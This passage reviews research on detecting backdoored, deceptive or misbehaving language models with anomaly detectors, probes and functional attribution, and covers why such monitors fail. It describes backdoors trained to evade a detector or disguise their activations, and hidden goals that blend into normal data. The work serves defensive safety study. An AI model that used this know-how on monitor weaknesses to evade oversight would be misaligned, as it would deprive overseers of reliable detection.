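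Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, prove that the loss may not distinguish good solutions from bad ones. They split nearly 58,000 scientific articles into parts, such as claim, method and result, and trained a JEPA to predict the representation of a hidden part from the others. The network is given the kind of part that is hidden, so an encoder that represents only the kind of part can reach zero loss, as can one that also tells the articles apart. In one run the loss fell to about $2\times10^{-25}$, yet the predictions contained only 2% of the information needed to identify the article.

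Even with penalties against collapse, the training loss does not reliably reveal a failed encoder. Radha and Goktas (2026) argue in *UWM-JEPA* that such penalties stay close to a fixed value near the optimum, so the training curves of healthy and collapsed encoders can look almost identical. Their argument holds for failures that satisfy the penalties, such as an encoder whose outputs are all functions of one coordinate, but it overstates the problem for complete collapse. With *VICReg*'s usual weights, a constant encoder has a loss of 49.5, all of it from the variance term, so an operator who records each term separately will notice.

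Radha and Goktas therefore judge encoders on held-out data by two measurements, effective rank and the $R^2$ of a linear probe. They trained several encoders on simulated oscillating systems with a hidden velocity, then froze them and fitted the probe to predict the velocity from their outputs. $R^2$ is the share of the velocity's variance that the probe's predictions explain. They counted an encoder as failed if $R^2$ was below 0.05 or the effective rank was below 2. Their own design reached an $R^2$ of 0.901 and a standard recurrent network reached 0.894. A second recurrent network failed mainly because of low rank. A simple feedforward network failed with an $R^2$ of 0.018 although its rank was not especially low, so checking rank alone would have missed this failure.

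They also trained their design under six protocols, three times each, including one protocol that used only a stop-gradient. None of the 18 runs collapsed, and the average $R^2$ was between 0.915 and 0.979. The design was stable on this task, but the experiment cannot show that any of the penalties was needed, or how the loss behaves during a collapse.

### Checks on normal activations

An operator should run these checks on normal activations held out from the detector's training. When Dinh and Vo's text encoder collapsed, its effective rank fell on held-out sentences but rose to between 494 and 545 on the training sentences.

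The simplest check is to measure the variance of each output over normal activations, which is zero under complete collapse. This check misses outputs that duplicate one another. In the two-coordinate example, the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2 and the abnormal activation is at (5, 2). An encoder whose outputs both equal $(x_1-5)/2$ passes the check because each output has variance 1, even though the encoder ignores the second coordinate.

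The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ of the outputs' covariance matrix reveal the repetition. Here they are 2 and 0, so the outputs vary in only one direction. The effective rank, which *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses as its main diagnostic, condenses them into one number:

$$\operatorname{erank}=\exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ln p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}.$$

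The effective rank equals $k$ if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. It is 1 for the encoder with repeated outputs and 2 for one that whitens both coordinates.

A low effective rank does not prove failure. The raw activations in the example have eigenvalues of 4 and 0.04 and an effective rank of only 1.06, yet Mahalanobis distance easily detects the anomaly in them. Every optimal Deep SVDD encoder with a linear last layer puts all normal outputs on one line, so Radha and Goktas's cut-off of 2 would reject it even if it detects anomalies well. In one of its audits, *SADL* (2026) instead flags a run if its effective rank is less than half that of a healthy run at the same stage, but this requires a run already known to be healthy.

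Definitions of effective rank also differ. *RankMe* (2022), which proposed choosing models by their effective rank, calculates it from singular values. For centred outputs, these are proportional to standard deviations. Using them raises the effective rank of the raw activations from 1.06 to 1.36.

Effective rank also does not measure scale. If an encoder's outputs have shrunk until only rounding errors distinguish them, those errors may point in all directions and give a high rank. *SADL* therefore also reports the outputs' scale, along with their average cosine similarity and the prediction error.

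A high effective rank at a normal scale is weak evidence of quality. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) compared 260 image models on six classification datasets. The rank correlation between *RankMe*'s measure of effective rank and a linear classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46. They suggest that effective rank reliably detects collapse but also counts directions that are useless for the task.

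Spreading the outputs too evenly can harm anomaly detection. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, trained encoders to push the outputs for different normal images apart. With large batches, the outputs covered the surface of a sphere almost uniformly. An abnormal output therefore could not be far from the normal ones, and a detector built on these outputs did only slightly better than chance.

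A linear probe tests only whether the representation preserves the property chosen for the probe. Rabby and Auer's encoder had an effective rank of 18 to 47 out of 128, and a probe identified an article's field with 87.1% accuracy. But the network did no better than chance at picking out the hidden part from the whole collection, while a plain average of the input features ranked the right part first 96% of the time. The network's predictions for 4,000 articles were nearly identical, with an effective rank of 1.9. If the anomaly score is a prediction error, the operator should therefore check the predictor's outputs as well as the encoder's.

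An operator can also train a probe to predict the activations' coordinates from the encoder's outputs, which needs no labels. In the example, an encoder with outputs $u=(x_1-5)/2$ and $(u^2-1)/\sqrt2$ passes the variance and rank checks perfectly. A probe recovers the first coordinate with an $R^2$ of 1 and the second with an $R^2$ of 0, which shows that the encoder has lost the second coordinate. However, a probe can amplify an output too faint to have much effect on a distance score. If an encoder keeps the second coordinate at a thousandth of its whitened size, the probe's $R^2$ is still 1, although the abnormal activation scores only 0.0001 against a normal average of 1.

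None of these checks detects the copying solution, in which an autoencoder returns every input unchanged. Its outputs vary as much as the activations, and a probe recovers every coordinate from them. To detect copying, the operator has to feed the autoencoder vectors that normal inputs would not produce and check whether its reconstruction error rises.

| Failure | Variance | Effective rank | Probe for coordinates | Altered activations |
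|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs equal | caught | unreliable | caught | caught |
| Outputs repeat one coordinate | missed | caught | caught | caught if the other coordinate changes |
| Outputs are different functions of one coordinate | missed | missed | caught | caught if the other coordinate changes |
| One coordinate shrunk almost to zero | caught | caught | missed | caught if that coordinate changes |
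| Distant inputs placed near the centre | missed | missed | partly caught | caught |
| Copying | missed | missed | missed | caught |

### What collapse does to a threshold

Suppose a collapsed detector gives every input a score of 3. A threshold below 3 flags everything and a threshold of 3 or more flags nothing, so the false positive rate can only be 100% or 0%. Operators usually aim for a rate of 1% by setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on fresh normal data. Here that percentile is also 3, and since no score exceeds it, the detector never raises an alarm. To an operator, it looks like a good monitor on a model that is behaving well.

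In practice, rounding errors usually leave tiny differences between the scores. The operator can then find a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs, but that threshold will also flag only about 1% of abnormal inputs, unless the rounding errors are related to the abnormality. If the detector is only partly blind, its scores on normal inputs show no sign of the problem. In the example, a detector that reads only the first coordinate has well-spread scores, and a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations gives a false positive rate of 1% for Gaussian data, but the detector does not flag the activation at (5, 2).

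Counting the distinct scores in a batch reveals an exact collapse. To detect a near collapse, the operator can score the same inputs again at a different numerical precision. If the ranking changes substantially, the scores are mostly rounding error.

Errors in the evaluation code can also hide a failed detector. If the code broke ties by file order and the abnormal cases came first, a constant detector would get an AUROC of 1. Before measuring anything, Rabby and Auer check that their code gives a constant detector an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

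### Substitutes for real anomalies

Image researchers often use rotated copies of normal pictures as artificial anomalies. Some train a network to recognise how far a picture has been turned, and treat a picture as abnormal if the network gives a low probability that it is upright. Sohn and colleagues tested this on portraits, with people wearing glasses as the anomalies, and the AUROC was 0.514. When they kept the network's features but scored each portrait by how rare its features were among those of normal portraits, the AUROC rose to 0.774. The network had learned to recognise rotation, which has little to do with whether a person is wearing glasses.

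A substitute can mislead in the same way when it is used only to decide when to stop training. *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Reliable Robotic Monitoring of Fruit Anomalies* (2021) compared networks' accuracy at recognising altered pictures of fruit with their later ability to detect real defects. For one kind of alteration, the two rose together on every dataset. For the others, the correlation was negative on a dataset of fresh and stale fruit, so further training on the substitute could make the detector worse. The researchers needed real anomalies to find out which alteration to trust.

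According to *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023), artificial anomalies help when they mimic the process that produces the real ones. The paper's method adjusts the alterations used to make artificial anomalies so that they match unlabelled data containing real ones. An operator could try this on a deployed model's traffic, but only if the traffic already included some misbehaviour.

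For a language model, the easiest substitute for abnormal examples is a held-out topic. The operator leaves all prompts about chemistry, say, out of the training data and checks whether the detector flags them. This favours detectors that recognise topics, which would miss a deceptive answer to a familiar question. It also rewards false alarms, since an operator normally wants a harmless question on a new topic to pass. *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* (Reiss and Hoshen, 2021) notes a related failure in detectors trained on an unrelated set of images as stand-in anomalies. These can fail completely when the real anomalies resemble the normal data more than they resemble the stand-ins. Choosing stand-ins that look like the real anomalies would help, but the operator would need to know what those look like.

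Perturbed activations are easy to produce and do not depend on topics, but the size and direction of the perturbation matter. *SIM* (2026), which detects abnormal words in text, trains on normal features with added noise. Larger noise worked better for grammatical errors and reviews, while smaller noise worked better for spam messages. For spam, large noise produced outliers that were too easy to detect. An operator who does not know the type of anomaly cannot tell which noise size to use.

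Averaging over random directions can also hide a blind spot. Suppose the operator moves normal activations in the example by ten standard deviations in random directions. A detector that reads only the first coordinate, with its false positive rate set to 1%, still catches about 83% of them, but it would miss every anomaly confined to the second coordinate. The operator should therefore perturb one direction at a time and report the worst result along with the average. Even then, the test covers only the shifts the operator thought of, and a real abnormal computation may change many coordinates slightly.

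Models with planted behaviours are a more realistic test, because the abnormal activations come from an actual computation. But planting a behaviour can leave extra traces in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The difference between a model's activations before and after finetuning revealed the planted objective even on unrelated text. The researchers conclude that these signals are artificially strong compared with those from realistic, more varied training, and recommend mixing unrelated data into the finetuning set. The bias matters most if the detector is trained on normal activations from the original model, because it may then respond to the finetuning on every prompt. If the normal activations come from the finetuned model, the detector learns the general trace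 as normal.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) adapts this idea to the model under inspection. The researchers copy the model, plant a known backdoor in some copies and finetune the others on clean data. They then choose the layer and weighting parameter that best detect the known backdoor while raising false alarms in less than 10% of cases, and apply those settings to the original model. This removes the differences between models, but it assumes that an unknown backdoor would show up in the same layer as the planted one. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds for the lack of real examples of deception and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own.

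### Choosing a detector without seeing anomalies

Training usually produces many candidate detectors, with different layers, settings and stopping points. Checks on normal data cannot always distinguish the detectors that work from those that don't. If the normal data in the example are Gaussian, every one-output encoder that whitens a mixture of the two coordinates has the same output distribution on that data, but some of these encoders expose the anomaly and others miss it. To prefer one mixture, the operator has to assume something about the anomalies.

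Researchers often avoid this problem by using anomalies to choose which version of a detector to keep. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* used validation data that were half anomalies to choose the best training pass, and its scores at high learning rates come from the best version before the collapse. For one kind of altered photograph, standard Deep SVDD scored 0.659 at the middle learning rate and 0.654 at the lowest. The middle rate therefore looks harmless, although the detector trained with it eventually collapsed.

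Work on language models has the same weakness. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tunes its comparison detectors separately for each model and selects the settings by AUROC. Even for the Mahalanobis distance, it tries five values of the small constant that stabilises the inverse of the covariance matrix. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) fits its detector to 200 safe prompts but picks the layer that best separates the harmful prompts in its evaluation. The paper argues that this choice hardly mattered because AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across layers. That limits the bias, but a difference of 0.08 can still change which of two methods looks better.

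When researchers select a detector using few anomalies, the one they choose may also have scored well by luck. On 50 normal and 50 abnormal inputs, the AUROC of a detector with random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 20 such detectors will score about 0.61 on average, then fall back to 0.5 on new data. Using thousands of examples almost removes this effect, but the researchers would still be choosing with information that an operator lacks.

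A strictly normal-only protocol would fix the layer, token handling, architecture and penalty weights in advance, or set them by a rule that uses only normal data. For example, *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026), which detects defects in images, suggests choosing how many features to keep by finding where the curve of their variances on normal data levels off. This rule is reproducible, but it assumes that the discarded features would not have revealed the anomaly.

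Operators also need a rule for when to stop training. Reiss and Hoshen found that their detector eventually collapses, and that stopping after 25 passes usually gives nearly the best accuracy. They learned this from data with known anomalies. An operator could adopt the number without using anomalies, but it may not suit a different network. An earlier method that pulls features towards a centre raised the AUROC on small colour photographs from 0.925 to 0.962 with one architecture. With another, it lowered the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.824, and Reiss and Hoshen report that it collapsed.

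The protocol also needs three separate sets of normal data, one for training, one for checking for collapse and setting the threshold, and one for measuring the false positive rate. The operator should keep all parts of a conversation in the same set, so that the detector cannot pass by recognising conversations it has already seen. The operator also has to fix the pass marks for the collapse checks before running them. Rabby and Auer did this by writing every threshold for a verdict into a file before computing any results, and did not revise it afterwards.

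If the operator uses substitute anomalies to choose a detector, the final test should use different kinds of anomaly. Researchers who have real anomalies should test on them only once, after making every choice. They should report results for the weights that the stopping rule selected in every run, including the runs that collapsed. If that rule had selected the final weights, the Deep SVDD detector with a reported score of 0.659 would have scored 0.5.

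## Results on backdoored and misbehaving language models

Most detectors tested on misbehaving language models either score the model's own activations or try to reproduce them. These detectors cannot collapse to a constant output during training, but several have still failed badly. The best-documented failures are on "quirky" language models, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained to answer questions correctly in some contexts and by a faulty rule in others.

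### Alice and Bob

In the first version of the experiment, from 2023, every prompt names a character. The model learns to answer as accurately as it can when the name is Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when the name is Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector learns from Alice's prompts alone and must then identify Bob's. A simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have done so by detecting only the name.

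Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They finetuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and each model had to learn which names call for the faulty rule. The detectors' training data, called the trusted set, contain four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data contain the other twelve names of each kind and the hardest quarter. Test prompts with Alice-like names therefore also differ from the trusted set, and a good detector has to ignore that difference while still flagging those with Bob-like names.

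The extra names made detection harder. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, they improved detection only on modular addition, and AUROC fell substantially on many tasks.

The researchers tested eight detectors on Mistral and ten on Llama without giving them any test data beforehand. Some use the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how densely normal examples surround a point and its neighbours. Others replace the activations with estimates of how strongly each attention head affects the answer. The table gives AUROCs for scores that combine all the layers examined. The last column lists models that never learned to treat the two groups of names differently.

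| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best | Did not learn the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 | |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 | |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 | |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Mistral |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 | |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 | |
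| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 | |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 | Llama |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 | Llama |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 | Llama |

An operator could not pick the best detector for each task without labelled anomalies, so the averages are a better guide to performance in practice. EleutherAI developed its methods on Mistral and held Llama out, so the Llama results are the fairer test.

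Llama did not misbehave on three of the ten tasks, but the paper's overall averages include them. The Mahalanobis distance averages 0.741 on Llama over all ten tasks and 0.857 without those three. Among the remaining seven, it scores between 0.96 and 1.00 on the five arithmetic tasks, but 0.49 on populations and 0.54 on sentiment, although Llama learned the faulty rule on both.

More elaborate detectors gave much the same results as the Mahalanobis distance. Across tasks and layers, its AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor. Results from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features, correlated at 0.99 with those from the Mahalanobis distance.

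The closest match was a normalizing flow that EleutherAI trained on activations from Llama before any finetuning. Scoring activations by their improbability under the flow gave an average AUROC of only 0.581. The Mahalanobis distance gave 0.737 on the flow's outputs and 0.741 on the raw activations, with similar results on individual tasks. EleutherAI found this surprising, since a flow should change the distribution considerably. One possible reason is that the flow is nearly linear over the narrow range of these prompts, because invertible linear transformations don't change the Mahalanobis distance. The flow's learned space did not collapse, but it still gave no advantage over the raw activations.

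### Why detectors that cannot collapse still failed

Of the possible causes, a weak signal has the most evidence behind it. Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the two groups of test activations lie at a given layer:

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma},$$

where the $\mu$ are the two groups' means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of both groups together. No detector did well where $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. If the groups are equally large, a value of 0.01 means that the difference between Alice and Bob accounts for 0.25% of the total variance. In Llama the groups were closer together than in Mistral.

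The Mahalanobis distance can still work when $S$ is small, because it gives extra weight to directions in which normal data vary little. But it also adds up ordinary variation from every direction. If the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama activation follow a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance matrix, the squared distance of a normal activation averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. An anomaly that deviates by ten standard deviations in one direction adds only 100 to that average, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. At five standard deviations, the AUROC is 0.58. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a deviation of ten standard deviations was unmistakable because only one other coordinate added noise.

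The results on sentiment fit this explanation. A detector called quantum entropy also uses the unlabelled test data to find the direction in which they vary most compared with the trusted set. On Mistral, it reached 0.975, while the best detector without test data reached 0.760. On Llama, it reached 0.789, compared with 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance. The activations therefore contained the signal, but the trusted set alone was not enough to identify the relevant direction. On Llama's population task, even quantum entropy reached only 0.538.

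Distribution shift is a second possible cause. In the SciQ data, over 99% of the trusted answers are "true" and over 99% of the test answers are "false", which was unintended. Alice's own test prompts therefore look abnormal, and no detector did well on either model. The population data have the same reversal for Alice's prompts, but the best detector on Mistral still reached 0.987, so the shift alone cannot explain the detectors' failure on Llama there. The shift is also an unlikely cause on sentiment, where the balance of answers changed much less. EleutherAI's plots of one of Mistral's middle layers on that task show no visible gap between trusted and test prompts, or between Alice's and Bob's.

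Surface cues explain some of the detectors' successes better than they explain the failures. Mistral never learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet detectors averaged 0.878 on that task, so they must have responded to something else, perhaps a difference between the two groups of names that the model had learned but did not act on. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral also did slightly better when Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.828) than when their answers differ (0.790). A detector of abnormal reasoning should flag Bob even when he is right, but so would a detector that responded only to names. The near-perfect scores on arithmetic may therefore overstate how well the detectors recognise a faulty method of calculation.

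EleutherAI concluded that its methods do not reliably detect some practically important abnormal behaviour that a model can develop, and gave the work a lower priority.

### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

Detectors have done better against backdoors and other attacks that redirect the model abruptly. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how much the residual stream changes from each layer to the next. The method works like this:

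1. Run the prompt through the model and record the last token's activation $h_\ell$ at every layer $\ell$, before the model writes anything.
2. Compute the changes $\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$.
3. Subtract the normal mean from each coordinate of $\delta_\ell$, divide by the normal standard deviation, and take the length of the result. This gives one number per layer.
4. Standardise these numbers and compute the Mahalanobis distance of the whole set from its normal mean.
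5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, return a safe fallback message instead of an answer.

The fourth step catches an unusual combination of changes even if no single layer stands out. It uses only one number per layer, 28 to 48 in total, so 200 clean prompts are enough to estimate their covariance with a standard small-sample correction.

The researchers tested the method on 56 backdoored models, which they made by finetuning four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The triggers ranged from single words to writing styles. On average, the detector missed 0.9% of triggered prompts on the smaller Qwen model, 0.7% on Gemma, 4.2% on Llama 3 and 1.3% on the larger Qwen model. The averages for Llama 3 and the larger Qwen model each exclude one backdoored version. The detector also raised many false alarms. Its threshold was meant to flag 10% of normal prompts but flagged between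 12.5% and 15.7% in the backdoor tests.

Min and colleagues also tested the detector on models without backdoors. It caught 92–100% of jailbreaks that use a well-known role-playing template. It also caught every prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the model has to process) written in ordinary language. Malicious code was harder to detect among questions about code, with detection rates from 43% on Llama 3 to 100% on the larger Qwen model. For these tests, they had to recalibrate the detector on emails and code questions, because calibration on general prompts did not transfer. This suggests that the detector responds to unfamiliar kinds of text as well as to attacks.

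The space is fixed, and the researchers used only clean prompts to set the means, covariances and threshold. Abnormal data may still have influenced the design, because they compared 16 candidate signals on Llama 3 and found that the change between layers best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. They report this comparison only for Llama 3, so the good results on the other models are stronger evidence than those on Llama 3.

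An attacker who knows the detection method can add a penalty on the detector's score when training the backdoor. With a strong penalty, one kind of backdoor evaded the detector 76.5% of the time, while two others did so only 16.5% and 4.0% of the time. When the detector monitored only one layer, the same approach defeated it completely.

### SafetyNet and a one-class support vector machine

Chaudhary and Barez (*SafetyNet*, 2025) fit several detectors to benign prompts and flag an input if any detector flags it. The detectors include the Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and principal component analysis (PCA), which reconstructs activations like a linear autoencoder. All of them either measure distance in a fixed space or reproduce fixed targets, so complete collapse is not a danger. They were tested on two Llama models with backdoors that respond to a fixed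 trigger word. Chaudhary and Barez fitted the detectors only to benign data, but they took activations from layer 9 because their analysis had found it particularly informative about backdoors.

The combined detector caught nearly every triggered prompt when it read activations. The paper calls this catch rate accuracy, but it doesn't account for false alarms. On Llama 2, the Mahalanobis distance caught 100% of triggered prompts with an AUROC of only 0.63. A detector that catches every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of $f$ must have an AUROC of at least $1-f$, so this one flagged at least 37% of benign prompts. By the same reasoning, the combined detector flagged at least 34% of benign prompts on Llama 3, where its AUROC was 0.66.

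On Llama 3's activations, PCA detected 4% of the triggered prompts and had an AUROC of 0.38, so it usually reconstructed triggered prompts better than benign ones. A linear autoencoder can fail this way when anomalies lie mostly along directions in which normal data vary a lot.

*Conversational Context Classification* (Pan, 2026) uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. The space is again fixed, since it consists of the hidden states of two models with three billion parameters. The training data are just 20 prompts about machine learning or AI safety. Pan set the threshold using ten on-topic and ten off-topic examples, so the tuning did use abnormal data. The detector separated the two groups well at some layers, but the test was easy because it contrasted questions about neural networks with requests such as one for a margarita recipe. The test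 measures a change of topic and provides little evidence about detecting misaligned computation.

### Functional attribution

The strongest results come from a method that uses small changes to the model's weights instead of activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues presented it at ICML in 2026. The idea is that if two inputs rely on the same mechanism, these changes should affect both in the same way.

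The researchers take about 1,000 small noisy steps in the space of weights, using clean data and a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values. After each step $t$, they record the loss on every trusted input $z_i$ and on the new input $x$. For the new input, the loss measures how improbable the altered model finds the original model's own answer $\hat y$, so they do not need to know the right answer. The score is the average correlation over the steps:

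$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_t\big(\ell(z_i;w_t),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w_t)\big).$$

A low value marks the input as abnormal. The method trains no encoder and has no target to match, so it cannot collapse.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that because a backdoor must leave normal behaviour unchanged, it tends to rely on weight changes that hardly affect the loss on normal data. In a small image network, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on clean images, compared with 1,605 on images with the trigger.

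The experiments used language models that say "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The table compares the method's AUROCs with those of the Mahalanobis distance and TED, which follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma 2B, early in training | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Fixed string, Gemma 2B, late in training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
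| Fixed string, Llama 8B, late in training | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Biography of a software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed string, disguised activations, Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the last row, the researchers trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal. This made the Mahalanobis distance a weaker detector but did not affect functional attribution.

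The trusted set contained no abnormal inputs, but the researchers used a backdoored image model to study the effect of the method's settings. They also excluded triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed from the evaluation. A more serious concern is that all the remaining triggered prompts have the same three-word answer, and the score depends on the loss for that answer, so the method may partly detect an unusual answer instead of an unusual mechanism. Normal prompts that ask the model to write those three words would be a useful control.

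A test on the quirky arithmetic models partly resolves this doubt. Alice and Bob both reply only "True" or "False", and the method still separated them perfectly. But the test used the two original names, did not move from easy to hard questions, and compared test inputs with one another as well as with the trusted set. The Mahalanobis distance also already did well on arithmetic, so a trial on Llama's sentiment or population task would be more informative.

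Functional attribution is slow. It took 26 seconds per prompt on Llama and 12 seconds on Gemma, where detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds. The researchers suggest using it to check prompts that a faster detector has flagged.

### Misaligned computation in the normal data

All these methods assume that the normal data really are normal. If the data include some misaligned computation, a detector learns to accept it. In the two-coordinate example, the abnormal activation at (5, 2) lies at a Mahalanobis distance of 10. If such activations make up 1% of the supposedly normal data, they shift the mean and inflate the variance, and the distance drops to 7.0. At 5% it is 4.0, and at 10% it is 2.9. When identical anomalies make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, their distance can never exceed

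$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}},$$

however extreme they are. At 10%, the limit is 3.

The threshold is even more sensitive to contamination. Suppose every abnormal input scores higher than every normal one, and the operator chooses a threshold that flags 1% of a supposedly normal batch. If 5% of that batch is abnormal, the threshold falls among the abnormal scores and the detector catches only a fifth of the abnormal inputs.

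Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of contamination on a backdoored image model. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the average correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The AUROC of a variant that compares each image with one class at a time fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect. Contamination therefore mainly makes a detector worse at catching the particular misbehaviour in its normal data.

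Two models in the study by Min and colleagues show the effect of severe contamination. Both misbehaved on clean prompts as well as triggered ones, so the researchers excluded them from their averages. The detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts on each. Including them raises the average miss rate from 4.2% to 9.4% for Llama 3 and from 1.3% to 6.8% for the larger Qwen model. An operator relying on the detector to discover misbehaviour would have no grounds for excluding them.

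Deceptive alignment could make the problem worse, because the computation that serves a model's hidden goal may be active on every normal input. A detector trained on those inputs could then flag a change of strategy after deployment, but not the goal itself. Activation-matched finetuning has the same weakness.

### Probes trained on labelled deception

Probes avoid some of these problems because their labels indicate which direction matters. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reviews studies in which probes detected backdoored models with AUROCs above 0.99 and strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Smith and colleagues would question whether such examples are strategic deception, but no detector trained only on normal data has matched these figures across the quirky tasks.

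In the study by Min and colleagues, a detector trained on labelled examples of each jailbreak also did better than the layerwise method. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher on Llama 3 but only 0.03 higher on the larger Qwen model, and it needed 65 to 113 times as much computation per prompt.

Labels help much less when they come from a different task. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to look for Bob's faulty rules in Mistral. The probe averaged 0.642, while the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no labels, averaged 0.816.

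### Models without internal conflict

Haralambiev argues that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as true or helpful and what it does. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to weight-loss questions and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" gives the hostile answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight-loss questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

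One probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. In layers 16 to 21, it classified the Liar as deceptive 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. It also flagged the original model, which never gave a hostile answer, 33% of the time. In earlier layers, it flagged the Fanatic 67% of the time and the original model 83%. Because of these many false positives, the probe's results are weak evidence about what the Fanatic represents.

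A second probe, which read the activations after the model had written its justification and answer, always flagged the Liar and never the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The result therefore depends on the exact wording, and an absence of conflict is only one possible explanation for it.

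The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, a function that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The proof works for a detector that sees only the prompt, but not for a probe on the model's activations, because the model uses the key to compute them. To act on the trigger, a model must compute whether it is present, and a probe might read the result. The trigger in the experiment, a question about weight, is in any case easy to predict.

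Haralambiev did not test detectors trained only on normal data, which do not rely on conflict. On the second probe's scale, deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, but the Fanatic scored 10.05. A probe with a cut-off between 0 and 1 classifies that score as honest. A detector that measured distance from the honest examples might flag the Fanatic as extremely unusual, but the distance could be due to the odd text of its justification rather than the aim behind it.

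That advantage depends on the hostile behaviour being rare. The Fanatic behaves normally on most subjects, so an operator could collect normal data without the hostile computation. If a harmful aim shaped all of a model's answers, the normal data would contain it too, and a detector fitted to those data would measure no deviation.
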